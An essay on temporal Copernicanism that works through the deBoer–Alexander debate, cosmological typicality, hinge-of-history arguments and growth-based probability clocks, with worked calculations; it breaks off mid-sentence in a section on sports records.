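# Temporal Copernicanism: judging whether one's own time is exceptional when growth accelerates

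## The claim that we live at an ordinary time

Temporal Copernicanism is the principle that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume our own position in time is typical. It is named after the Copernican principle in astronomy, which denies that the Earth has a privileged place in the universe. People mostly use it to doubt claims that our time is exceptional. If someone claims that the great turning point of history will fall within our lifetimes, a temporal Copernican replies that very few lifetimes could contain such an event, so ours probably won't. Rival estimates of how improbable this makes the claim differ by a factor of several hundred.

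The recent debate began in 2024 with *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, in which the American essayist Freddie deBoer took issue with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had been warning that artificial intelligence would soon bring about the most consequential revolution in human history. Modern humans have existed for 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. If they last another 50,000, which deBoer treats as a conservative assumption, they will have existed for 300,000 years in all, of which Harari, with luck, will live through 100. deBoer asks how likely it is that those 100 years overlap with the most important period in the 300,000.

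deBoer put the stretch at ".33%" of human existence. The right figure is a tenth of that: 100/300,000 is one part in 3,000, or about 0.033 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, noticed the slip, which costs deBoer nothing, since the smaller number suits his argument better. A longer future would suit it better still; if humanity lasts a million years in all, the share falls to 0.01 per cent. The word "overlaps" pulls the other way. A period has a length of its own, and a 100-year life touches a 100-year period whenever the two begin within a century of each other, which happens about 200 times in 300,000, or 0.067 per cent. For a period a thousand years long the chance is about 0.37 per cent. That is eleven times the original figure, though still small.

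deBoer did not claim that nobody could ever live at a special time. He called it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doubted that the evidence was there, partly because he thinks technological and economic growth slowed down about fifty years ago.

### From place to time

deBoer borrowed his principle from cosmology, so its record there matters. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but the principle is much younger. According to the historian Dennis Danielson, in *The Bones of Copernicus* (2009), the cosmologist Hermann Bondi coined the phrase in the middle of the twentieth century, for the idea that the Earth "is not in a central, specially favoured position". deBoer tells the familiar story in which people put the Earth at the centre partly out of a natural inclination to think themselves special. Danielson's evidence goes against this. In Aristotle's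 physics earth was the heaviest element and the centre was simply where heavy things settled. Dante put the lowest pit of hell there. Galileo was pleased to report that the Earth, now a planet, was no longer the sump of the universe. The reading of Copernicus as a humiliation seems to have appeared first in France, more than a century after his death.

Cosmologists use the Copernican principle to infer how matter is distributed. The universe looks much the same in every direction from here, but it could also look that way if it were arranged in shells around us. If our viewpoint is nothing special, however, observers elsewhere also see the same in every direction, and it follows that matter has the same density everywhere on large scales. This conclusion is called the cosmological principle. Nobody can travel far enough to check directly whether our viewpoint is special, and *Cosmology without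 the cosmological principle* (2026) treats the premise that it isn't as a purely philosophical assumption. The Princeton cosmologist Jim Peebles, however, told Danielson that observation had by now made the cosmological principle "a done deal".

In 1948 Bondi and his colleague Thomas Gold went further and proposed what they called the perfect cosmological principle, which *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History* (2012) describes as the postulate that the universe has neither a privileged place nor a privileged time. Because galaxies are moving apart, a universe that always looks the same must keep producing new matter to fill the gaps, as their steady-state theory proposed. The theory made predictions that astronomers could test, and it failed. The decisive evidence was the discovery in 1965 of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from a hot, dense early universe.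 According to *Eight Physicists and Astronomers* (2012), this discovery made the classical steady-state theory impossible. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) uses the perfect cosmological principle as an example of a prominent scientific principle that failed.

The present also looks special because observers can still see evidence that the universe is expanding, and so can find out that their time is special. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer, whose work Danielson describes, considered what astronomers will see a hundred billion years from now. The other galaxies will have receded from view, the background radiation will be undetectable, and no evidence of the expansion will remain.

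So in astronomy, where the idea came from, the assumption that we are typical has held up well for our place in the universe but badly for our time. This does not refute deBoer's argument, because he says he means a human timeline and not a cosmic one, but he cannot cite the astronomers' success as support for it.

### Typical by what measure?

Some astronomers still reason from typicality in time, usually because they have little other evidence. *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (Olson 2017) estimates how many expanding civilisations we might see in other galaxies. The answer depends on the chance that advanced life evolves on a suitable planet, which is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Olson sets this chance by assuming that humanity appeared at the mean or median date for such life. If the chance were very high, early civilisations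 would have taken most of the habitable planets long ago and we would be latecomers. A lower chance makes the typical date later, so it can be adjusted until the typical date is now.

Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, starts instead from the observation that our date looks odd. Stars will shine for about 10 trillion years and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of the starlit era. The Sun is also not an M-dwarf, though over three quarters of all stars are. M-dwarfs are small red stars that can burn for trillions of years. Kipping found that these facts fit the hypothesis that the smallest stars never produce observers better than they fit luck, by a factor of about 1,600. The calculation treats us as a random draw from all the observers there will ever be.

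*The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) concludes that our time is typical. About 32 per cent of all the stars that will ever exist have already formed, which puts us neither at the beginning nor at the end. This is compatible with the history of starlight having hardly begun, because most stars form early and the small ones last a very long time. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) notes that in the standard model the universe has a beginning and no end, which makes any observer at a finite date, including us, look atypical. Whether our time is typical therefore depends on what we measure, and the word "typical" does not specify a measure.

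Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, go further and argue that typicality in time has no good definition. To say that a place is typical one compares it with an average. Take some quantity, such as the density of gas, and average it over larger and larger volumes; since the universe is uniform on large scales the average settles down, and one can see how far the local value lies from it. The same recipe for time would be

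⟨A⟩ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ A(t) dt, as T grows towards the end of time.

Comparing the present with an average over all time fails if time has no end. Star formation is dying out, so its integral stays finite while T grows without limit, and the average rate is zero. Every epoch in which stars form is then atypical, which is uninformative. For other quantities, nobody can compute the average, because it depends on unknown physics and on what future civilisations decide to do to their surroundings. Ćirković and Balbi compare believing that the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough.

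They do not claim that our time is special, and they expressly decline to endorse "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own times are paramount. They also allow reasoning from typicality within a stretch of history over which the relevant quantity behaves fairly uniformly. DeBoer's calculation has trouble meeting this condition. An average over his 300,000 years exists because the period is finite, but he also needs the chance of a momentous event to have been about the same in every century since the first humans. That is plausible for asteroid strikes but very hard to believe for inventions.

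### The sum as a probability

deBoer's one in 3,000 is a prior, the probability one gives to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. More exactly it comes from a uniform-position prior, which makes every equal stretch of a history equally likely to contain the event (or the observer). Cut 300,000 years into 3,000 centuries, give each the same chance, and each gets 1/3,000. The physicist Carlton Caves, criticising Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long a thing will last from its age, gave the idea a stricter form in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. There the temporal Copernican principle is a symmetry: the probabilities for how long something lasts do not depend on when it began. An atom that might become excited at any moment satisfies this well. Caves adds that one would not expect every situation to.

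The prior changes once we know that the event has not happened yet. We then need the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened so far. Suppose deBoer's 3,000 centuries contain exactly one great transformation, and 2,500 of them have passed without it. The chance for the next century is then 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. This is six times the headline figure, though the assumptions are the same. Whether it is the right figure depends on whether the event must lie in the future, and "the most important period" could be in the past.

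The claim that one's own time is typical depends on the reference class, the set of people or moments among which one counts oneself as typical. A century is 0.04 per cent of the years of human history so far, but deBoer reports that the people now alive are about 7 per cent of all the people so far. The shares differ because population has grown roughly exponentially, as economic output has for long stretches of recent history. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year, which gives a constant doubling time. At 2 per cent a year, a quantity doubles about every 35 years.

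A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Kipping's 1,600 is a Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after taking the evidence into account. deBoer's prior of one in 3,000 is odds of 1 to 2,999, which a Bayes factor of 1,600 would turn into 1,600 to 2,999, a probability of about 35 per cent. Such a prior is therefore a real obstacle but not an enormous one. Evidence of that strength is common in everyday life. People accept far less likely things, such as that a stranger has a particular telephone number, on a single person's word.

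### Position and self-importance

After Alexander objected to the essay, deBoer restated his case in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. He argued that we are "definitionally more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary" and that our minds incline us to overstate our own importance. He later repeated the second point in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he traced this tendency to the nature of consciousness and observed that people in every era have expected the end or the renewal of the world.

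Two separate arguments support the claim that we live at an ordinary time, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that if extraordinary times are rare, most times are ordinary. This doesn't tell us how likely our own time is to be ordinary unless we know how rare the exceptions are, and it doesn't show when they occur. We can also look up the date and the rate of economic growth, so we aren't in the position of someone dropped into history at random. The second argument is that if nearly everyone believes their own age is decisive, the belief is poor evidence that it is. But people living in decisive ages would have the same bias. An Englishman in 1800 who believed his times were extraordinary was right, though he may have believed it out of vanity.

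### The steps of the judgement

Judging whether a momentous event is likely in one's own lifetime requires doing five things, and deBoer does most of them in a single calculation without saying so.

1. State the event. "The most important period of human history" is not something anyone could check. deBoer later did better. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, he offers Alexander a bet that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by such things as unemployment, GDP and wages.

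2. Choose what to count. This is the clock, the quantity in which one measures position in history: years, births, economic output or something else. A good clock is one on which equal amounts carry roughly equal chances of the event. deBoer used years.

3. Measure it. One needs the amount that falls within the lifetime and the amount in the history as a whole. For years this is easy, at least up to the present. For births and output it takes a good deal of historical reconstruction.

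4. Choose a prior. It may be uniform on the chosen clock or not, and it has to deal somehow with a future of unknown length. deBoer's extra 50,000 years were a guess that did this job.

5. Add the evidence. Multiply the odds by the Bayes factor for what one can observe about one's own time, with some allowance for the human habit of finding it important.

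## Saying exactly what event is in question

DeBoer asks first about "the most important period in human history" and then about "a particularly important period". Only one period can be the most important, but any number can be particularly important. If ten particularly important periods are scattered at random, the chance of living through one of them is about ten times the chance of living through the single most important one. "The most important" is also unclear, because it can mean the most important so far or the most important there will ever be. Other people in the debate mean the first event of its kind, an event after which nothing comparable can happen, or a time when one person can do an unusual amount of good. Each of these claims has its own prior.

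### So far, or ever

Suppose that each century's importance is a random draw from the same distribution, with no trend. The chance that the nth century is the most important so far is then 1/n, and the chance that it is the most important of all N centuries is 1/N. DeBoer's figures put us in about the 2,500th century of 3,000, so the two chances are 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 3,000, and the difference hardly matters. But if humanity lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries, a century that holds the record today has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of keeping it.

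The gap is even wider if one counts people. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) supposes that our descendants settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, so that about a trillion trillion people are still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential of them would be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. But only about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the chance of being among the million most influential of those is about 1 in 100,000. So one needs a view about how many people will live after us to call AI the most important invention ever, but not to call it the most important so far.

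### Firsts, maxima and endings

When MacAskill published an early version of his argument online in 2019, one commenter distinguished firsts, such as the first year in which anybody was called Steve, from maxima, such as the year with the most Steves. A thing can happen for the first time only once, and the supply of new things may run out, so one might expect firsts to cluster near the beginning of history, but this gives no reason to expect the year with the most Steves to come early.

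Farming, writing, printing and space travel all arrived in the last 4 per cent or so of the 250,000 years that modern humans have existed. For most of that time, anyone who expected such firsts to come soon would have been wrong. These events are early in human history only if a long future lies ahead, and even then they may not be the most important ones, since later firsts might matter more.

Some first-time events are also the last of their kind, most obviously human extinction. Another is what MacAskill calls value lock-in, in which some group or machine gains the power to keep its values in force indefinitely. He associates this idea with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect an AI much more intelligent than humans to bring it about. Bostrom called controlling such an AI "probably the last challenge we will ever face".

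For events like these, even a perfectly steady danger produces a prior that leans towards early dates. If the hazard rate is h per century, the chance that the event comes in century n is

h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹,

because the previous n − 1 centuries must pass without it. At 1 per cent a century, the next century has a 1 per cent chance of containing the event and the hundredth from now has about 0.37 per cent. deBoer's uniform prior fits a constant danger only if the event can recur. How steeply the prior should fall is the main point on which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree. There is a further difficulty, which is that neither extinction nor lock-in has ever happened to humanity, so history has no past cases to count.

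### A time when one person can do a lot

The phrase "the hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive that humanity ever faces. MacAskill restates the idea in terms of influentialness, which he defines as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. The hinge of history hypothesis is then that we live at the most influential time ever. The version he goes on to assess is that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

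He chose this definition because it bears on a practical decision. Longtermists, who give great weight to how the far future goes, can spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5 per cent, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. That is a strong reason to wait unless opportunities now are unusually good, so longtermists want to know when an extra unit of resources would do the most good.

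The more influential of two times can be the less eventful one. Suppose that events in the twentieth century did three times as much as those in the seventeenth to settle how the long-run future goes, but that the twentieth century had five times as many people. The twentieth century was then more eventful, yet the average person in it had only three-fifths as much influence as the average person in the seventeenth. Influence also depends on how many people already work on a problem, because the definition concerns the next unit of resources, and the first person to work on a neglected danger can usually do more than the ten-thousandth.

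Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of the human race but has no way to find this out. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential. Similarly, an educated European in 1600 faced some risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but nobody then knew of the risk or could have reduced it. But people can have influence without using it. Somebody who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and who could have talked him out of politics but didn't, counts as highly influential.

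The definition is imprecise about whose beliefs count. Mogensen noticed that MacAskill calculates expected good using our own probabilities, yet treats past people's ignorance as a limit on their influence. If the probabilities are ours, their ignorance should reduce only their chance of finding the right thing to do, not the good they could have done. Mogensen suggests fixing this by asking what people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then valuing the result using our beliefs.

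He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to repair. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping the values of an age, for instance through religious institutions, as direct spending. Investment could instead be defined as any use of resources for a distant payoff, but then nearly everything a longtermist wants to do is investment, and there is no choice left between the two.

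Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is about a different event from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might die out. MacAskill's hypothesis includes the assumption that humanity will have an enormous future, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Mogensen proposes assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, which greatly raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. If they are, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is 1 in 7,700. The overall chance is therefore at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's one in a million trillion. This seems right, and it shows that MacAskill's figure was so small largely because of how he worded the hypothesis.

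MacAskill also considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. This claim is a better guide to action, since few people can expect to pass money on for longer than that. It also has a much higher prior probability.

### A definition that makes past cases countable

The economist Robin Hanson defines the event by growth rates and avoids the word "important". In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he describes history as a few eras of steady exponential growth, with sudden switches between them. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and after the switch to industry the world economy doubled about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first switch and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson calls such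 a switch a singularity. Fire, writing and computers don't qualify, because none of them changed the basic rate of growth.

Farming and industry count as two cases under this definition, so Alexander doubled his estimate for the single greatest advance so far to get a prior of about 30 per cent for a singularity within a lifetime. He treats the chance of an apocalypse as a separate question and admits he doesn't know how to calculate it.

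The definition also yields a forecast that anyone with reliable output statistics could prove wrong if it failed. A switch of the same size as the last two would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article has "a week to a month", which fits the six-year doubling time he had estimated elsewhere for a fully industrial economy.) In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will change, in the space of five years, to doubling every month or faster.

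The count of two switches depends on which model is used. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted several curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. The model he prefers has three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) and so two switches. Another model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but adds a mode that begins around 1730, in which output doubles every 58 years. This splits the Industrial Revolution into two steps, which raise the growth rate about 15-fold and then about fourfold. That makes three switches, or only one if a switch has to be at least 60-fold.

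If growth had sped up smoothly, there would be no separate cases to count. Hanson tested one simple smooth curve, a hyperbola, and it fit badly, with an average error of 10 per cent and a prediction of infinite output in 2004. This is stronger evidence against the hyperbola than against smooth acceleration in general. Holden Karnofsky, in *a note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode could follow. Two cases, identified largely by one economist's curve-fitting, are not many, but nobody has as many for extinction or lock-in.

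### One sentence, three claims

The sentence "AI will be the most consequential revolution in history" is close to Harari's warning. Nobody could bet on it as it stands, but it contains at least three claims that one could test, directly or through a proxy.

One claim, about growth, is that *before 2100, AI will cut the world economy's doubling time to three months or less*. That would be a switch on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. To exceed the speed-up from farming as well, the doubling time would have to fall to about three weeks. The difficult steps in estimating the claim's probability are choosing what to measure the rate of switches against and then measuring that quantity. Two switches in 2,500 centuries is a rate of 0.08 per cent a century if one counts in years, but the rate for the present century is far higher if the chance of a switch depends on how much people produce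 or invent. The claim could also be true without much else changing permanently, since an economy might double every month and leave governments and values as open to revision as they are now.

Another claim is that *before 2100, AI will cause human extinction, or somebody will use it to permanently lock in their own values*. Extinction is easy to define, though nobody would be left to confirm it. Permanence is harder because people in 2100 couldn't verify it. They would need a stand-in, such as a single government that had ruled every country for 25 years without a serious rival. The choice of prior matters most for this claim, because a record with no cases is compatible with many hazard rates, and the answer depends heavily on how one spreads belief among them before looking at any evidence about AI.

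The last claim is about influence: *a million dollars spent this decade on making AI safe will do more expected good than the same sum spent directly in any other decade of the next thousand years*. A uniform-position prior over decades gives this a probability of 1 in 100, before any allowance for population. Nobody can observe expected good, but the price of reducing risk is indirect evidence of it. If specialists in 2050 find that a given reduction in risk costs less than it does today, the claim is probably false. The case for the claim therefore depends mostly on evidence that good opportunities exist now, that they will get scarcer or more crowded, and that people today know enough to identify them. MacAskill thinks later generations will be better at identifying them.

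## Why counting in years fails when activity grows

Great technical changes look much rarer when counted against years than when counted against what people produce and invent. Alexander starts from this difference in his reply to deBoer. He sorts events into three classes, loosely following an argument by Toby Ord.

Some events, such as asteroid strikes, are equally likely in any year because they don't depend on what people do. Alexander accepts deBoer's calculation for these events. Other events become more likely in proportion to the number of people born. If every birth has the same chance of producing the greatest playwright in history, a century with ten times as many births is ten times as likely to produce that playwright. A third group becomes more likely in proportion to technical and economic advance. Alexander includes inventions, nuclear weapons, global warming and the singularity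 in this group. He says new weapons were plainly more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century after 184,500 BC, but admits that this kind of advance is harder to measure than years or people.

Real events fit these classes only roughly. Someone who never learns to write can't become a great playwright, so the number of literate people is probably a better clock for playwrights than the number of births. One outcome can also have causes in several classes. For example, human extinction could come from an asteroid, a natural plague or a weapon. The rates of these causes then add, and the one that grows fastest eventually makes up most of the total.

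### Two checks against the past

Alexander tests deBoer's method on past near-disasters. He suggests that humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. That was 41 years before Alexander wrote. If such events fell evenly across the past 300,000 years, the chance that the worst of them fell in the last 41 would be about 1 in 7,300. The biggest climate shock of the same period, he adds, is also happening now, and these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences" keep adding up. (The right figure is three in ten thousand; Alexander repeats the slip he had caught in deBoer.)

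The first check gives much the same result whether one picks Petrov's false alarm or the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nobody could have destroyed humanity before modern weapons existed, so the closest case of *self*-destruction had to be recent. Natural near-disasters could have happened much earlier. The best-known candidate is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, though Alexander calls it overrated, and years are a reasonable clock for eruptions. So the check refutes the idea that every kind of momentous event falls evenly across years, but it doesn't show which clock suits events other than self-destruction.

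The climate check is weaker. Alexander concedes in a footnote that the Eemian change, 130,000 years ago, was larger, though it took several thousand years. He also concedes that he may be cheating by not defining "biggest climate shock", and he is confident only that ours is the biggest of the past few millennia. Over 3,000 years, any given century has a 1 in 30 chance of containing the biggest shock, so it is no great coincidence if ours does.

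The two checks are not independent either, since nuclear weapons and carbon emissions both grew out of modern industry. Alexander also knew the dates when he chose the examples. If he could have picked from a hundred kinds of disaster, each spread evenly across years, the chance that the worst case of at least one kind fell in the last 41 years would be about 1.4 per cent. That is still low enough to count against using years as the clock, but it is about a hundred times higher than 1 in 7,300.

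### The rule of accumulated activity

If people made 100, 300 and 600 inventions in three successive centuries, an invention picked at random would have a 60 per cent chance of coming from the last century, though that century is only a third of the period. The greatest invention would have the same chance of coming from the last century, provided that an invention's greatness doesn't depend on when it was made.

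The general rule needs a little calculus. Let events arrive at a rate r(t), so that the chance of one in a short time dt around date t is r(t) dt. The total of this rate from the beginning of history to the present, T, is

m(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt.

This is the accumulated activity, which equals the expected number of events so far. If events arrive independently, statisticians call the pattern a non-homogeneous Poisson process. Random Services' online textbook chapter *Non-homogeneous Poisson Processes* gives the standard theory, and the rule follows from it in three steps.

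1. The chance that history contains exactly one event is m(T) e^(−m(T)).
2. The chance that history contains exactly one event and that it falls within dt of date t is r(t) dt × e^(−m(T)), because the event must happen there and no other may happen anywhere else.
3. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives r(t) dt / m(T), the chance that the event fell at that date, given that there was exactly one.

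The date of the event therefore has density r(t)/m(T). *Multiple change-point Poisson model for threshold exceedances of air pollution concentrations* (2010) explains that the dates of n events are distributed like n independent draws from this same density. A constant rate makes the density flat, which gives deBoer's uniform-position prior over years. If the rate varies, position in history is uniform only when measured in accumulated activity. *Models for the Claim Number Process*, a textbook chapter on insurance claims, describes accumulated activity as the "operational time or inner clock" of the process.

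*Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) gives a method for simulating such events that illustrates the rule. One draws a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the total activity, and looks up the date when accumulated activity reached that amount. In the imaginary history of a thousand inventions, a draw of 0.25 gives the date of the 250th, which came in the middle century.

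r(t) is the rate of the particular event in question. Population or output can stand in for it only if the chance of the event per person, or per unit of output, is the same at every date. The rule also assumes that events don't set each other off, but inventions plainly do. If events come in bursts, the average share that falls in each period can stay the same, but the events in any single history will be more clustered than the rule implies.

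### Steady exponential growth

Suppose that activity has grown at a constant rate g for a long time. The share of all events so far that fell in the last D years is then

1 − e^(−gD).

If activity grows at 3 per cent a year, the last 40 years hold about 70 per cent of all events, whether the growth began 300 years ago or 300,000, because activity long ago was so small that it adds almost nothing to the total. Those 40 years are only 0.013 per cent of 300,000 years, so counting in years understates their share of events by a factor of more than 5,000. Even with slower growth, the last 40 years hold a large share of events, 55 per cent at 2 per cent a year and 33 per cent at 1 per cent.

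In terms of a doubling time d, the same share is 1 − 2^(−D/d), so the last doubling time always holds half of everything. In *Doubling Time*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (2000) illustrates this with algae that double every day on a lake. On any day, half of the algae have appeared since the day before. He found the same pattern in a Princeton library whose shelves held every volume of the *Astrophysical Journal* since 1895. After he adjusted for changes in page size, the halfway point fell fifteen years before his visit. He adds that visitors fifteen years earlier would also have found the halfway point fifteen years back.

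The best-known example is the claim that most scientists who have ever lived are alive now. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price put the share at 80 to 90 per cent (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). He added that by the end of a normal career, a young scientist could expect to have lived through the same share of all scientific work done by then. His book reported that science doubled every ten or fifteen years, according to a 1963 review in The New York Review of Books. A 45-year career spans three doublings of fifteen years, for which the formula gives 87.5 per cent.

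Half a century later, *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* (Gastfriend) checked the claim with counts of doctorates from five countries. The number of scientists was by then doubling about every 18 years. Assuming that people earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80, those who had earned theirs between 1959 and 2012 were still alive, and they made up 90 per cent of the total. The formula gives 87 per cent for those 53 years, which is as close as one could expect, since Gastfriend had to extrapolate the early figures for most of the countries. *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) still gives 80 to 90 per cent. Science had grown many times over since Price wrote, but the share had hardly changed, as one would expect if growth was close to exponential.

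### Growth in stretches

No human activity has grown at 3 per cent for 300,000 years. Semi-exponential growth describes the past better. This is growth that is only roughly exponential, or that is exponential in stretches with different rates. The table divides an invented history of 300,000 years into three such stretches, with no jump in activity between them.

| Stretch | Growth per year | Share of years | Share of events |
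|---|---|---|---|
| First 290,000 years | 0.01% | 96.7% | 0.004% |
| Next 9,800 years | 0.1% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Last 200 years | 3% | 0.07% | 93.1% |
| Last 40 years alone | 3% | 0.013% | 65.2% |

Including the long period of slow growth lowers the last 40 years' share of events only from 70 to 65 per cent. The growth rates are round numbers, and the first, 0.01 per cent a year, is much too high, because over 290,000 years it would multiply activity about four trillion times. But with no growth at all in that period, the last 40 years would still hold 65.1 per cent of events. Large errors about the Stone Age therefore barely change the answer, as long as activity then was tiny compared with today's.

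### Growth that is not exponential

Growth alone isn't enough to produce such figures. Suppose activity rises as a power of time, tᵏ, counted from the start of history. The last fraction f of history then holds a share 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ⁺¹ of all events, which is about (k + 1)f for small f. If activity rises as the square of time, the last 40 of 300,000 years hold about 0.04 per cent of events, only three times their share of the years. To reach 70 per cent, k would have to be about 9,000. The percentage growth rate of such a curve is k/t, which falls as history gets longer, so recent years never hold as large a share of events as they do under exponential growth.

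Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case activity is k/s, where s is the number of years left before that date. *Bandit Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026), a paper about an optimisation algorithm that uses random events of this kind, proves that the expected number of events between b and a years before the date is

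k log(b/a).

The 900 years between 1,000 and 100 years before the date therefore contain, on average, as many events as the next 90 years, or the nine years after that.

For the same growth rate today, hyperbolic growth gives recent decades a smaller share of events than exponential growth does. A hyperbola that grows at 3 per cent now grew more slowly in the past, so earlier activity was higher than on an exponential curve that ends at the same level. If activity of the form k/s is growing at 3 per cent now, the infinite date is 33 years away, and the last 40 years hold only about 9 per cent of the events in 300,000 years. For the steeper curve k/s², also growing at 3 per cent now, the share is 37.5 per cent. The share therefore depends on how long activity has been growing that fast, as well as on today's growth rate.

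Looking forward, the k/s curve makes further events certain, since its total grows without limit as s approaches zero. No real activity can become infinite, so the curve must fail somewhere before the date. (The proof avoids the problem by stopping a small distance short.)

Growth in a finite world eventually slows, and many quantities follow an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling. Suppose activity follows a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, and initially grows at 3 per cent a year. When activity reaches half its ceiling, the last 40 years contain 62 per cent of all events so far. A century later they contain 36 per cent, and after a thousand years 4 per cent. By then activity is flat, so counting in years works well again, provided the count starts from the rise. The share falls faster if the total number of events has a ceiling,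 as it would if there were a fixed stock of discoveries to make. The last 40 years then contain 54 per cent of events so far at the midpoint, but only about 10 per cent a century later.

The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so it is hard to predict when growth will slow. In 1963, Price thought science was already nearing that point. If science grew another hundredfold, he argued, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. His logic was sound, but he expected the slowdown too early, and scientific output kept growing, according to an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Price had also allowed that a new S-curve can start where the old one levels off. He thought this had happened at the end of the Middle Ages, when universities began to be founded faster.

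### Does a slowdown rescue the count in years?

In his reply to Alexander, deBoer argues that the slowdown he sees since about 1970 makes talk of continuous exponential growth "nonsense". He compares two time travellers. One goes from 1910 to 1960 and finds that ordinary American homes have acquired plumbing, electricity, refrigerators and telephones. The other goes from 1960 to 2010 and finds better versions of the same things.

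Suppose he is right. If activity grew at 3 per cent a year until fifty years ago and at 1 per cent since, the last 40 years still hold 55 per cent of events, compared with 70 per cent without the slowdown. Even if growth stopped completely fifty years ago, they hold 48 per cent. Activity that stops growing remains at its highest level, and if each unit of activity carries the same chance of an event, the expected number of events each year depends on that level.

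Alexander, however, suspects that inventions depend on proportional advance. In his example, a change in farming that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 transforms people's lives more than a new tractor that raises one from 10,000 to 10,100, though the two gains are almost the same size. If each doubling of output carries the same chance of a great invention, then time should be measured by the logarithm of output, and great inventions arrive at a rate proportional to the growth rate. When growth is steady, the logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so years are the correct measure after all for as long as the steady growth has lasted.

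In the history from the table, with no growth before farming, activity grew by a factor of e^9.8 in the farming stretch and e^6 in the last 200 years. The last 40 years account for 1.2 of the 15.8 units on the logarithmic clock, or 7.6 per cent. This is far below the 65 per cent share by activity but still more than 500 times the share by years. The logarithmic clock is also much more sensitive to the remote past. Restoring the 0.01 per cent growth of the first stretch cuts the logarithmic share to 2.7 per cent but barely changes the share by activity.

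DeBoer's slowdown matters a great deal on this clock, because if growth had stopped 50 years ago, the last 40 years would contain no events. So he and Alexander disagree partly about whether great inventions come from the amount of activity or from its proportional growth.

Whether important inventions come faster as activity grows depends on how much harder they get. Suppose the effort needed for another invention of the same importance rises in proportion to all the effort so far. The rate of such inventions is then current activity divided by accumulated activity, and under steady exponential growth that ratio is constant and equal to the growth rate, g. Gastfriend thinks science is getting harder for the individual scientist, but he replies that it also builds on itself, as when better statistics led to better machine learning, so even a small advance is useful to a huge number of other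 researchers. Both effects are real, but he doesn't measure which is larger. For nuclear accidents, the amount of activity seems the better guide, because weapons can still go off by accident after the stockpile stops growing.

### Every generation can be right

DeBoer also objects that, on Alexander's scheme, someone living in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s "had just as much cause" to think their times extraordinary. Many people did think so. Tyson quotes the editor of an 1852 science yearbook, who found progress so rapid that even a far larger book couldn't have summarised a year of it, and noted that more people were working in science than ever before. In 1890 the astronomy writer Agnes Clerke was just as impressed by the previous 25 years. DeBoer's argument works only if most of these people were wrong, but if they meant that their age had produced the greatest advances *so far*, they may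 well have been right.

The mathematics comes from sport. In 1975, according to the review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a researcher named Yang tried to explain why athletes break records so often by the growing number of people who compete. The physicist Joachim Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the argument. Suppose that Nₖ people compete at the kth games, each only once, and that every performance is a draw from the same distribution. The best performance so far is then equally likely to belong to anyone who has ever competed, so the chance that it happened at the latest games, the nth, is

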